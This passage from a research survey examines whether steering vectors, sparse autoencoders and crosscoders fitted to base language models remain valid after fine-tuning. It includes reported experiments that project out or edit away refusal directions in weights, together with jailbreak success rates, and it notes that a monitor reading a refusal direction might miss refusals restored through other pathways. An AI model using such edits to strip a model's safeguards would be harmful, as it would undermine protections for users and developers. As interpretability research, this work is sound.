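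In all three models, each kind of training moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and from those produced by the other two kinds of training. The directions after ordinary supervised fine-tuning and ORPO remained the most similar. In Gemma, the cosine between these two fell from 0.8 to 0.72 through the later layers. By the calculation above, projecting out one model's direction in the other would remove only 52% to 64% of the intended component. Sampling noise doesn't explain the differences between directions, since directions computed from resampled prompts had cosines above 0.9 with one another.

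Nguyen and colleagues steered each version towards refusal with its own vector, not one taken from another version. They measured how many of 250 jailbreak prompts still succeeded and tested general knowledge with 200 questions from the MMLU benchmark.

| Model | Training | Successful jailbreaks, no push → coefficient of 20 | MMLU accuracy, no push → coefficient of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | supervised | 43% → 35% | 53% → 53% |
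| Gemma 2 9B | supervised with reasoning | 36% → 17% | 43% → 43% |
| Gemma 2 9B | ORPO | 3% → 3% | 45% → 47% |
| Qwen3 8B | supervised | 33% → 6% | 59% → 30% |
| Qwen3 8B | supervised with reasoning | 32% → 31% | 65% → 59% |
| Qwen3 8B | ORPO | 16% → 8% | 50% → 34% |

The same steering coefficient nearly eliminated successful jailbreaks in one version of Qwen and had almost no effect in another. It also halved the first version's MMLU score. Llama's MMLU accuracy fell even further at a coefficient of 10, from 36% to zero in the supervised version and from 32% to 4% in the version with reasoning. These are single runs, and with 250 prompts a difference of a few points could be chance, but the largest differences are much larger than that.

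The best layers for steering also differ between versions. Nguyen and colleagues steered each version at the five layers where activations on harmful and harmless prompts differed most, relative to the size of the activations. In Gemma, these were layers 27 to 31 after ordinary supervised fine-tuning and layers 22 to 26 in the reasoning version. Steering the reasoning version at later layers, which had the largest causal effect on refusal in a separate test, reduced successful jailbreaks by 5 points, compared with 19 at layers 22 to 26. An operator who recomputes the vector but keeps the old layer and coefficient may still get a poor result.

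### A direction that gains an effect

Fine-tuning can also make a model respond to a direction that had no effect before. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin et al., 2025) reports an example involving backtracking, where a reasoning model breaks off ("Wait, ...") and tries another approach. The paper compares Llama 3.1 8B with the reasoning model DeepSeek built from it by distillation.

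The distilled model wrote solutions to 300 problems, and GPT-4o marked the places where it backtracked. Ward and colleagues then ran the same solutions through both models and recorded the activations at layer 10. To get a steering vector for each model, they averaged its activations from 13 to 8 tokens before each instance of backtracking and subtracted the average over comparable positions in all solutions. This window usually falls at the start of the preceding sentence, before any word such as "Wait" appears. Using this window gave a more effective vector than using the backtracking tokens themselves.

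The vectors from the base and distilled models had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. When Ward and colleagues added either vector to the distilled model, the share of words such as "wait" and "hmm" rose by a similar amount. Neither vector produced backtracking in the base model at any strength they tried. The base model's activations therefore contain a direction that only the distilled model uses to backtrack. Laubrock's truth direction in OLMo 2 similarly had a large effect on the answer only after supervised fine-tuning.

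Several controls support this reading. The average activation and vectors for other steps of reasoning, such as deduction or setting up the problem, had much less effect. However, random noise also raised the share of "wait" somewhat. When Ward and colleagues applied the model's output matrix directly to the base model's vector, it didn't raise the probability of "wait" or "but", so later layers must turn the vector into backtracking.

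The same vector makes a poor probe. Activations have a sizeable component along it in many contexts and don't reliably indicate, through that component, when the model is about to backtrack. Ward and colleagues suspect the component is one of several signals the model combines. Anyone who tested only whether the vector predicts backtracking would have rejected it, even though it works for steering.

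This experiment is an incomplete test of reuse. The activations came from the base model, but the text and marked positions came from the distilled model, so nobody could have built the vector before the distilled model existed. The experiment also covers only one pair of models.

### Swapping trained vectors

Sinii and colleagues trained their vectors with reinforcement learning on maths problems instead of computing them from contrasting examples. They added a vector at every layer, starting at zero, and froze all the model's weights. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this raised average accuracy from 14.3% to 42.9%, almost as much as training all the weights, which raised it to 43.8%.

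They then exchanged the full sets of vectors between related models and measured

normalised gain = (A_donor − A₀) / (A_own − A₀),

where A₀ is the recipient's accuracy without vectors, A_own its accuracy with vectors trained on it, and A_donor its accuracy with vectors trained on another model. A gain of 1 means that the borrowed vectors are as good as the recipient's own, and a negative gain means that they make it worse.

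| Recipient | Vectors from base | Vectors from chat | Vectors from maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, base | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, chat | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, maths | 0.36 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, chat | 0.55 | 1.00 | −0.34 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, maths | 0.32 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 1.00 | 0.28 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 0.74 | 1.00 | – |

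Half of the 14 swaps gave about a third of the full gain or less. Vectors worked best when moved from a base model to its chat version, giving 0.55 to 0.94 of the full gain. Moving them the other way gave only 0.28 to 0.38. This is the opposite of the pattern for refusal, and it makes sense if reinforcement learning on a base model mostly strengthens abilities that chat training keeps. But the normalisation may exaggerate the difference. If a chat model gains less from its own vectors, the same improvement in points is a larger share of the full gain.

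Alibaba made the maths models by continuing to pretrain the Qwen2.5 base models on mathematical text. Vectors from the base models kept only 32% to 36% of their gain in the maths models, much less than in the chat models. Transfer between the chat and maths models, which both derive from the base models, worked worst, and in one case the transferred vectors lowered accuracy.

Sinii and colleagues infer that fine-tuning largely preserves the directions that improve mathematical performance. Their results support this for some pairs of models, but part of the gain may have a simpler source. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vector trained for the last layer mainly makes "To" more likely as the first word of the answer, and adding "To" to the prompt achieved about three quarters of that vector's gain. A vector could also gain many points by making the model's choices less random, since the untrained model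 scored 14.3% when it sampled words in proportion to their probabilities but 24.8% when it always chose the most likely word. This effect might transfer even if the directions for reasoning did not.

### From one reasoning model to the next

In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) built a vector that makes the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B recheck its work less often. They applied it unchanged to DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview and Nvidia's Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B, which are both versions of the DeepSeek model trained further with reinforcement learning.

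Researchers usually build such a vector by comparing the activations of paragraphs that contain words such as "wait" or "verify" with those of other paragraphs. Zhuang and colleagues restarted the model ten times from each of 541 places with such words. The model started to reflect or change its approach in at least eight of the ten attempts at only 36 of these places. Zhuang and colleagues used only these 36, and also removed directions that encode the subject of the question.

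| Model | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Reflection words per answer | Change in reflection words |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 60.8% → 78.4% | 39.1 → 10.7 | −73% |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B | 66.2% → 81.6% | 76.9 → 39.8 | −48% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 72.6% → 81.2% | 35.1 → 14.5 | −59% |

The vector still works on both successors, although it suppresses reflection less than in the original model. Zhuang and colleagues used the same layer and coefficient throughout and didn't fit new vectors on the successors, so we can't tell whether the weaker effect comes from the direction, the coefficient or the successors' stronger tendency to reflect. Choosing the 36 places carefully also helped on the successors, where the vector scored 5 and 6 points higher than one built in the usual way.

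The accuracy gains may come mainly from saving tokens, which is useful but doesn't mean that the vector improves the reasoning. Answers had a limit of 4,096 tokens, and a model that uses fewer tokens on checking is more likely to finish within it. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the vector raised the original model's accuracy from 18.2% to 50.4%, an even larger gain.

### Steering written into the weights

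So far, the steering vector stayed outside the model. Developers can also build a projection into the weights before they release a model, and users may then fine-tune the edited version. If a matrix W adds Wz to the residual stream, removing the component along a unit direction d gives

Wz − d(d·Wz) = (W − ddᵀW)z,

so replacing W with W − ddᵀW has the same effect as projecting out d each time the model runs. A constant push has no equivalent, because Wz depends on the input and the push does not. But one can strengthen an existing component by using W + a·ddᵀW.

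In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited five chat models (3 to 14 billion parameters) in this way. One edit suppressed refusal and the other made answers shorter. They then trained all the weights further, either with supervised fine-tuning on OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset, or with reinforcement learning against a reward model. In both cases, only about 0.1% of the training examples worked against the suppression of refusal.

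| Model | Original | After the edit | Edit, then supervised fine-tuning | Edit, then reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning without the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% | 99% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% | 96% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% | 98% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% | 79% |

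*Share of 100 harmful prompts that each model refused.*

Supervised fine-tuning restored much of the refusal, while reinforcement learning left it almost as low as before. This may be because OpenOrca contains written refusals that the model can copy. Reinforcement learning can only reward refusals that the model produces, and the edited models rarely refused. Glass and colleagues caution that the two procedures also used different data and settings. After training, the edited SOLAR still refused 17 points less often than the unedited SOLAR, which the same training had raised to 79%. They nevertheless count SOLAR as a complete reversal because the edited model's final rate slightly exceeds the original 60%.

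The edit for shorter answers mostly lasted through supervised fine-tuning. It cut the average length from 108 to 61 tokens, and fine-tuning raised that only to 69. The effect fully persisted in the three Llama models but disappeared in SOLAR.

One might expect fine-tuning to restore refusal by undoing the edit. To check, Glass and colleagues compared the edit E with the later fine-tuning update U and computed

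reversed share = −⟨U, E⟩ / |E|²,

where ⟨U, E⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. If fine-tuning subtracted the edit exactly, U would be −E and the share would be 1. The highest value in any of the 20 runs was 0.0079, or 0.79%, and the average was 0.09%. How far the behaviour returned had no significant correlation with how far the weights recovered along d.

Fine-tuning did change the weights along d, however. Its updates were 2.9 times as large along d as along random directions, but they had little in common with what the edit had removed. The row vector dᵀW determines which inputs make the matrix W write along d. The part that fine-tuning added to this vector had an average cosine of only 0.071 with the original, so the matrices now write only very weakly along d, and in response to different inputs.

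Glass and colleagues conclude that the models refuse through other pathways. The experiment doesn't show whether the edit left these pathways intact or fine-tuning created them. If the conclusion is right, removing d again would not suppress the recovered refusals, and a monitor that reads d might miss them. They did not test this by projecting out d again after fine-tuning, so the conclusion is an inference from the weights. Their measures of recovery treat all inputs alike, so they could miss the effect of a small update that lines up with frequent inputs.

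In an unedited model, the old refusal direction is still available, and the OLMo checkpoints suggest that the model keeps using it after later training. The edited model could only learn to refuse in another way because the edit had blocked that direction, so its result doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning routinely replaces the old direction.

### What a fair comparison needs

Du and colleagues, Ward and colleagues, and Sinii and colleagues compare a vector from the original model with one refit on the fine-tuned model, but Zhuang and colleagues do not. Du and colleagues added each vector at its natural length, so an original vector that failed might have worked with a larger coefficient. Ward and colleagues varied the strength and found that the original vector performed about as well as the refit one, despite an angle of 42° between them.

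A larger coefficient could also do more damage. None of the experiments that swapped vectors between versions tested unrelated abilities, and the MMLU results of Nguyen and colleagues show that even refit vectors can do a lot of damage. Counting stock refusal phrases can hide this damage, because a model that writes nonsense instead of "I'm sorry" appears to have stopped refusing. A better test would try both vectors at a range of strengths and layers and compare their side effects at settings where they change the target behaviour equally.

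Such a test takes little compute for difference-of-means vectors, since Du and colleagues needed only 256 prompts to compute a refusal vector. Refitting the vector is then usually easier than finding out whether the old one still works, though the layer and coefficient need checking either way. Reuse could save much more compute with vectors trained by reinforcement learning, since Sinii and colleagues had to generate 2,048 answers for every training step.

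## Do sparse autoencoders still describe the model?

An SAE fitted to a base model can fail on the fine-tuned model in two ways. It may reconstruct the new activations poorly and so miss part of what the model computes. Or it may reconstruct them well while its latents become active on different texts, so that their old labels no longer fit. The first problem is easy to detect because computing the reconstruction error |x − x̂|² requires no labelled examples, whereas checking a probe does.

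On most chat models, SAEs trained on the base model reconstruct activations somewhat worse than SAEs refit to the chat model, but they remain usable, at least outside the deepest layers. It is much less clear whether their latents keep the same meaning.

### Swapping SAEs between base and chat models

In July 2024, Connor Kissane, Robert Krzyzanowski and colleagues published the first test of this kind. They fitted an SAE to a middle layer of each of three base models and their chat versions, then tried each SAE on both versions of its model. They trained and tested the SAEs on the Pile, a large general text collection, without a chat template.

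| Model receiving the SAE | SAE fitted to | Active latents | Increase in loss | Loss recovered | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | base | 95 | 0.12 | 98.71% | 31.9% |
| Mistral 7B, chat | base | 126 | 0.10 | 98.85% | 39.1% |
| Mistral 7B, chat | chat | 101 | 0.08 | 99.01% | 30.8% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B, base | base | 22 | 0.36 | 96.58% | 25.6% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B, chat | base | 18 | 0.24 | 97.64% | 40.8% |
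| Qwen1.5 0.5B, chat | chat | 27 | 0.43 | 95.75% | 23.9% |
| Gemma v1 2B, base | base | 39 | 0.45 | 95.63% | 22.4% |
| Gemma v1 2B, chat | base | 219 | 6.99 | 25.32% | 1,599% |
| Gemma v1 2B, chat | chat | 60 | 0.06 | 99.40% | 20.9% |

*These figures leave out a small number of unusually large activations.*

Judged only by loss recovered, the base SAE seems to transfer almost perfectly to Mistral's chat model, recovering 98.85% compared with 99.01% for the refit SAE. But it explains only 60.9% of the variance, compared with 69.2% for the refit SAE, and uses 25 more active latents. On Qwen's chat model, the base SAE recovers more of the loss than the refit SAE but leaves far more of the variance unexplained.

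Loss recovered makes a reconstruction look better than it is, because it compares the damage from the reconstruction with the damage from setting a whole layer to zero, which here raises the loss from 1.70 to 10.37. Kissane and colleagues call this baseline very unrealistic. In another of their tests, Mistral's chat model answered about 50 instructions, and they inserted the SAEs only at the answer tokens. The base SAE recovered 97.4% of the loss, yet the loss still tripled from 0.16 to 0.49, so the typical probability the model gave to its own next token fell from 85% to 61%. The refit SAE did only slightly better, at 63%, so most of this damage comes from using an SAE at all, not from reusing an old one.

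A reconstruction can also recover more than 100%. On user prompts, the Qwen chat model's loss fell from 4.20 to 3.69 with the base SAE. Chat training doesn't teach a model to predict what users write, so the base SAE may have lowered the loss by undoing some of the fine-tuning. If so, an SAE scores higher for removing the changes that a researcher wants to study. Kissane and colleagues warn that this makes losses on user prompts hard to interpret.

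A good loss also doesn't show that an SAE has learned anything meaningful. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs with parts frozen at random values matched fully trained ones on cross-entropy loss. Versions with a frozen dictionary explained only 27% or 43% of the variance, compared with 81% for a trained SAE.

### Where reconstruction breaks down

Kissane and colleagues left out fewer than 1% of the activations. In Mistral's chat model, nearly all of these were at newlines or at the special token that opens every text. In Qwen's chat model, they were about one in 600 activations, always within the first ten positions. Including them raised the base SAE's unexplained variance from 39% to 68% on Mistral and from 41% to 260% on Qwen. The refit SAEs did not have this problem, and briefly training the base SAEs further on the chat model's activations largely fixed it.

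A likely reason is the size of these activations. If a vector is 50 times as long as usual, a 2% change from fine-tuning moves it by the full length of an ordinary activation. An SAE that learned the old vector precisely will then make a very large error.

For Gemma v1 2B, the base SAE failed on the chat model even without these tokens. It activated 219 latents instead of its usual 39, and its reconstruction was far worse than always returning the mean activation. Kissane and colleagues attribute this to the unusually large difference in weights between the two models. Such a failure is easy to notice because it shows up in both the reconstruction error and the number of active latents.

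The course project *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* tested public SAEs on a Mistral 7B model fine-tuned on mathematics and a Gemma v1 2B model fine-tuned on Python code.

| | Mistral 7B, base → maths | Gemma v1 2B, base → code |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine between old and new activations | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Active latents | 83 → 90 | 54 → 85 |
| Increase in loss from the SAE | 0.15 → 0.16 | 0.51 → 4.21 |
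| Unexplained variance | 32% → 42% | 3% → 1,127% |
| Mean correlation of each latent's activity in the two models | 0.96 | 0.39 |

The Gemma result is weak evidence about the effect of training on code, because that model started from the chat version, on which base SAEs already fail. The last row is more interesting because it compares latents one by one on the same tokens. On Mistral, nearly all of the 1,000 sampled latents were active on the same tokens as before fine-tuning. Even on Gemma, about 10% had a correlation above 0.8, so a few latents may still activate as before when the SAE as a whole is useless. However, the project used only general text, and a model fine-tuned on maths could well differ more from its base on maths problems, which is what people would use it for.

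How well a base model's SAEs work after fine-tuning also depends on the layer. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six layers of Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words over several steps instead of writing from left to right. On the chat version, SAEs from the base model did almost exactly as well as refit ones at layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23. At layer 27, the deepest tested, the base SAE raised the loss much more than the refit one, especially on the model's own answers. The studies of ordinary chat models mostly test layers well before the last, so their good results may not hold in the deepest layers.

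### New text or new weights?

When someone uses a base SAE on a chat model in practice, both the model and the text differ from those used in training, because the SAE was trained on web pages rather than conversations. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects using six pairs of base and chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, two pairs each from Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They trained SAEs on each base model at about 35%, 55% and 75% of its depth, using two billion tokens of web text. All their SAEs have 65,536 latents and keep exactly 100 active, so a base SAE can't improve its score by activating more latents, as it may have done on Mistral.

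The base SAEs' unexplained variance rose by about 5 percentage points when they were applied to real conversations instead of web text, still on the base model. It rose another 2 to 3 points when the activations on those conversations came from the chat model. Overall, the base SAEs left about 9 points more variance unexplained than SAEs trained on the chat model and on conversations. The true gap is probably a little larger, because Galichin and colleagues trained the chat-model SAEs on a quarter as many tokens.

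The text therefore reduces the base SAE's performance about twice as much as the fine-tuning does. The Qwen2.5 results are consistent with this. Their base SAEs lost very little performance in any of the tests, and Galichin and colleagues suggest that this is because Qwen's pretraining data already included many conversations. They didn't test that explanation, and it doesn't apply to every Qwen model, since Qwen1.5 has a 17-point gap in the first table.

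The training text can also determine which concepts an SAE finds. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and Nanda fitted two SAEs to the same chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B, varying only the training text. The SAE trained on the Pile had no small set of latents that reproduced the model's refusal direction, and its most relevant latent steered refusal less well than the direction itself. The SAE trained on conversations reconstructed the direction better and had more useful latents for steering. According to Galichin and colleagues, the same work shows that an SAE fitted to the base model can also approximate the refusal direction if it is trained on conversations.

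A refit SAE is therefore not always a good standard of comparison. If it was refit only on web text, it may miss the same concepts as the base SAE, and the two will get similar scores.

Longer texts are a smaller problem. The SAEs in *Llama Scope* (2024), a public collection for the Llama 3.1 8B base model, were trained on passages of 1,024 tokens. On documents of 8,192 tokens, their reconstruction error over the last 1,024 tokens was 12% higher than on the training data, and the number of active latents rose from 50 to 55.

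### The feature drift hypothesis

Galichin and colleagues argue that similar activations do not fully explain why base SAEs reconstruct chat models fairly well. They ran the same web text through the base and chat models in each pair and found that the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9 at 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on depth. They propose that fine-tuning keeps the old concepts but changes when and how strongly each one is active. They call this feature drift.

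They support this with two measurements on those tokens alone. The explained ratio compares the SAE's error with the distance between the two models' activations:

ER = |x_chat − SAE(x_chat)|² / |x_chat − x_base|²,

with both squared distances averaged over tokens. A ratio below 1 means that the SAE's reconstruction is closer to the chat model's activation than the base model's activation is. The values were between 0.3 and 0.7. The intersection ratio is the number of latents active in both models divided by the number active in either:

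IR = |f_base ∩ f_chat| / |f_base ∪ f_chat|.

The Jaccard similarity between the two models' sets of active latents ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 active latents per activation, the models shared between 18 and 67.

Both results are weaker than they look. Two activations of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9 have a squared distance of 0.2. All the selected tokens have a lower cosine, so any SAE with a squared error of 0.2 or less gets an explained ratio below 1, and the ratio mostly reflects how well the SAE reconstructs chat activations. The intersection ratio lacks a baseline. As noted earlier, an SAE with a fixed number of active latents swaps some of them after any change, and Galichin and colleagues don't report how many it swaps after a random change of the same size. Without that number, we can't tell whether fine-tuning reassigns latents systematically or just disturbs them.

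### Old latents and the refusal direction

Their case study on refusal tests the hypothesis more directly. In Gemma 2 2B, they ranked the base SAE's latents by how much more active they are on harmful than on harmless instructions, just before the model begins its answer. They did this separately for the base and chat models. Only 5 of the top 64 latents appear in both lists, so mostly different latents respond to harmful instructions after fine-tuning.

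They then tried to rebuild the chat model's refusal direction from the dictionary directions of the top latents, using only positive amounts of each.

| Built from the top 64 latents of | Cosine with the refusal direction | Safe answers to harmful prompts after removing it | Refusals of harmless prompts after adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| the chat model | 0.51 | about 10% | about 50% |
| the base model | 0.34 | about 70% | under 5% |

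Without intervention, the chat model answered essentially all of the 100 harmful prompts safely. Removing the direction built from the chat model's latents had about as much effect as removing the real refusal direction. Galichin and colleagues conclude that the chat model refuses using concepts that the base model already had.

A cosine of 0.51 is weak evidence for this, though. If the dictionary were 65,536 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the 64 closest to the refusal direction would combine to a cosine of about 0.49 with it. The comparison isn't exact, because Galichin and colleagues chose latents by their activity rather than their closeness to the refusal direction, but it shows that a large dictionary can approximate a direction it doesn't contain.

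The removal experiment is better evidence. By the projection formula in the previous section, removing a direction with a cosine of 0.51 removes only about a quarter of the component along the refusal direction. Yet this removal made the model comply with most harmful requests. The 64 latents therefore probably capture something that matters for refusal beyond their overlap with the refusal direction. A control would be to remove random directions that also have a cosine of 0.51 with the refusal direction.

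The small overlap between the two lists may also be partly due to the input format rather than the fine-tuning. The chat model's inputs used a chat template and the base model's used a simpler format, so the measurements come from different tokens in different contexts.

### Could fine-tuning still have added new concepts?

Good reconstruction doesn't rule out new concepts, because a concept can be important without contributing much variance. A concept that is active on one token in a thousand, and makes up a tenth of the activation's squared length there, accounts for about 0.01% of the total squared length. The 9-point gap between base and refit SAEs could therefore include about 900 such concepts. Crosscoders, which learn from both models at once, do find latents that seem to belong only to the chat model.

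A new concept would also activate old latents. If fine-tuning adds a completely new direction to the activations of harmful prompts, some of the 65,536 latents will have encoder weights that overlap with it by chance, and these latents will become active on harmful prompts. Old latents would then be active on new texts, as they would be under feature drift. A researcher could distinguish the two explanations by checking what the 64 latents stood for in the base model. If they were active on texts about refusing or apologising, the chat model has probably reused old concepts. If they had nothing to do with refusal, a new direction is more likely. Galichin and colleagues report which latents became active but not what they stood for in the base model.

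The hypothesis also assumes that a dictionary lists the model's concepts, but two SAEs for the same model can give quite different lists. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that SAEs with 131,000 latents for one layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents, though they differed only in their random starting weights. Whether a chat model needs a "new" latent may therefore depend on which SAE one uses.

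None of this shows that the hypothesis is wrong. Ward and colleagues' backtracking vector, for example, is a direction that exists in a base model and gains a function through fine-tuning. But fine-tuning could easily reuse most concepts and add a few new ones, and the reconstruction scores would be much the same.

### When activations stay close but latents change

Even small fine-tunes can change a model's latents considerably. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) started from the chat version of Gemma 3 1B and the public SAEs for that version. He trained all the weights separately on each of four tasks: logical inference (MultiNLI), school mathematics (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak), and tool calls. Each run used 2,000 examples, except the tool-call run, which used 50. He then used 100 test examples per task (13 for tool calls) to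 compare the model before and after fine-tuning.

| Task | Layer 7, activations | Layer 7, latents | Layer 22, activations | Layer 22, latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusal | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calls | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

*Mean cosine between the original and the fine-tuned model, using the SAEs with 262,144 latents.*

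In the three longer runs, more than half of the change in the latents at layer 22 happened within the first 400 examples. Chopra concludes that what the model represents changed a lot even though the activations stayed stable.

Much of the contrast may arise because activations often share a large component that is the same for every text, which keeps their cosine high. If this component makes up 90% of the squared length, two activations can have a cosine of 0.96 even though the remaining parts, which carry the information about the text, have a cosine of only 0.6. An SAE subtracts a constant vector and encodes what is left, so its latents reflect a difference that barely lowers the raw cosine. Thresholds amplify this difference, since a tiny change can make a latent just above its threshold drop to zero. Chopra doesn't report the reconstruction error after fine-tuning, so it is unclear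 whether the SAE describes the new activations correctly with other latents or now describes them badly.

Chopra also looked up the published labels of the latents that switched on or off most often. Many were unrelated to the task. In the mathematics run, a quarter of those at layer 22 were about computer code. If latents respond to fine-tuning on unrelated tasks, a researcher can't infer from their labels alone what the model has learned. Chopra also concluded that refusal training acts on earlier layers than other training, but this has little support. He counted 30 changed latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, but his method lists ten latents for each direction of change it flags as unusual, so the counts reflect only three flagged directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

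SAEs that reconstruct better can have less useful latents. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) fitted SAEs to a base model and to fine-tuned versions of it. The SAEs for the fine-tuned models had much lower reconstruction errors with fewer active latents, but those for the base model were far better at recognising AI-written text.

### Chat versions in public collections

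Because training SAEs for every layer takes a lot of compute, most researchers download them. The available collections differ in which versions of a model they cover, base or chat. Google DeepMind's first Gemma Scope, for Gemma 2, was mainly for base models and included SAEs for the chat version only at the 9-billion-parameter size. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, all of them base models except Qwen3.5-27B, which is a chat model.

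*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) includes a chat variant of every tool made for the Gemma 3 base models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) describes these variants as tools for analysing chatbot behaviour. McDougall and colleagues made them by training the base SAEs further on conversations, with user prompts from public datasets and answers from the Gemma models. This adapts the SAEs to the new text and the new weights together. It also makes the base and chat SAEs easier to compare, because each chat latent begins as a copy of a particular base latent. However, an SAE that starts from the base model's concepts might be slower to find new ones. McDougall and colleagues cite earlier results that few latents need replacing, but they don't compare their chat SAEs with ones trained from scratch.

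The published scores usually leave out the tokens on which reused SAEs perform worst. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that both Gemma Scope collections and Llama Scope exclude the tokens that mark the start and end of a text. *Qwen-Scope* filters out very large activations but doesn't state the exact limit. In two of its models, most of these activations occur at the first token. If the same tokens aren't excluded when these SAEs are applied to a fine-tuned model, a handful of them may dominate the result.

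### Reasoning models

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of base SAEs on distilled reasoning models. Researchers who study these models have fitted new SAEs instead. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) used four of DeepSeek's distilled models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and averaged the activations over each sentence of the reasoning. This gave about 430,000 sentences from 12,102 questions, far less data than the two billion tokens used to train each of Galichin and colleagues' SAEs. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) used only 500 maths problems and 2,048 latents for the smallest of these models, on the grounds that kinds of reasoning steps vary much less than language in general. Such small SAEs can show where a model checks its work or changes its approach, but they can't replace a general SAE, which has to describe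 every token.

The indirect evidence is mixed. In the reinforcement learning run described earlier, a frozen SAE's reconstruction hardly got worse, although it was poor from the start. Distillation moves activations further. Tsatsos's mean cosines for distilled models, 0.79 to 0.96, lie between the 0.67 of the Gemma coding model, where the SAE failed, and the 0.96 of the Mistral maths model, where it mostly worked. These cosines come from different layers and texts, so they allow only a rough guess that base SAEs will work on some distilled models and fail on others. Reasoning traces are also long and unlike web pages, and SAEs reconstruct unfamiliar text less accurately. Measuring the reconstruction error on a few thousand tokens of a model's own reasoning would give a much better answer than the cosine and requires no new training.

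## How does a crosscoder compare two versions of a model, and when does it mislead?

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. Researchers use it to look for concepts that only one of the models has, such as those a chat model might have gained in fine-tuning. The original design greatly overcounted these concepts. Later versions are more accurate but still can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the chat model uses on different texts.

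### Why an SAE for one model is not enough

An SAE fitted to the base model has no latent for a direction that fine-tuning adds. The new direction may show up only as a slightly larger reconstruction error and some old latents activating on unexpected texts, neither of which identifies it.

An SAE fitted to the chat model may contain the new direction, but among tens of thousands of others, most of which also exist in the base model. Matching its latents with those of a base SAE doesn't help much, because even two SAEs for the same model can share as few as 30% of their latents. At that rate, 70% would look new even if fine-tuning had changed nothing. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which follows concepts through pretraining, explains that an SAE's latents are tied to the activations it was trained on, so they can't show which concepts two checkpoints share.

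### One code, two sets of directions

Anthropic researchers introduced the crosscoder as a way to follow concepts across the layers of one model, and then applied it to pairs of models. The description here follows Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. The same text goes through the base and chat models, which gives a pair of activations, x_base and x_chat, for every token at the chosen layer. A single encoder reads both:

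fⱼ = ReLU(uⱼ·x_base + vⱼ·x_chat + bⱼ).

Latent j thus has one strength fⱼ per token, which applies to both models. The decoder gives it two directions, pⱼ for the base model and qⱼ for the chat model:

x̂_base = c_base + f₁p₁ + … + fₙpₙ and x̂_chat = c_chat + f₁q₁ + … + fₙqₙ.

If both models activate a concept on the same texts, one latent can describe it in both, even if fine-tuning has rotated its direction, because p and q can differ. If only the chat model has the concept, p should be zero. Training minimises

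|x_base − x̂_base|² + |x_chat − x̂_chat|² + λ Σ fⱼ(|pⱼ| + |qⱼ|),

where λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty.

The penalty adds the norms of p and q separately because this pushes small decoder directions to exactly zero, which produces latents that belong to one model. An ordinary SAE on the joined activations would instead penalise the length of p and q joined into one vector, √(|p|² + |q|²). If |q| is 1 and |p| is 0.1, the base direction p adds 0.1 to the sum of norms but only 0.005 to the length of the joined vector, so the joint penalty does much less to shrink it. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a later Anthropic note by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that the joint version produces no latents exclusive to one model.

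To sort the latents, researchers compare the two norms. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, define the relative norm difference as

Δ = ½ · (1 + (|q| − |p|) / max(|p|, |q|)).

The score is 0 if the latent has no direction in the chat model, ½ if its norms in the two models are equal, and 1 if it has no direction in the base model. Latents count as base-only up to 0.1, shared between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only from 0.9. A chat-only latent can therefore have a norm in the base model of up to a fifth of its norm in the chat model.

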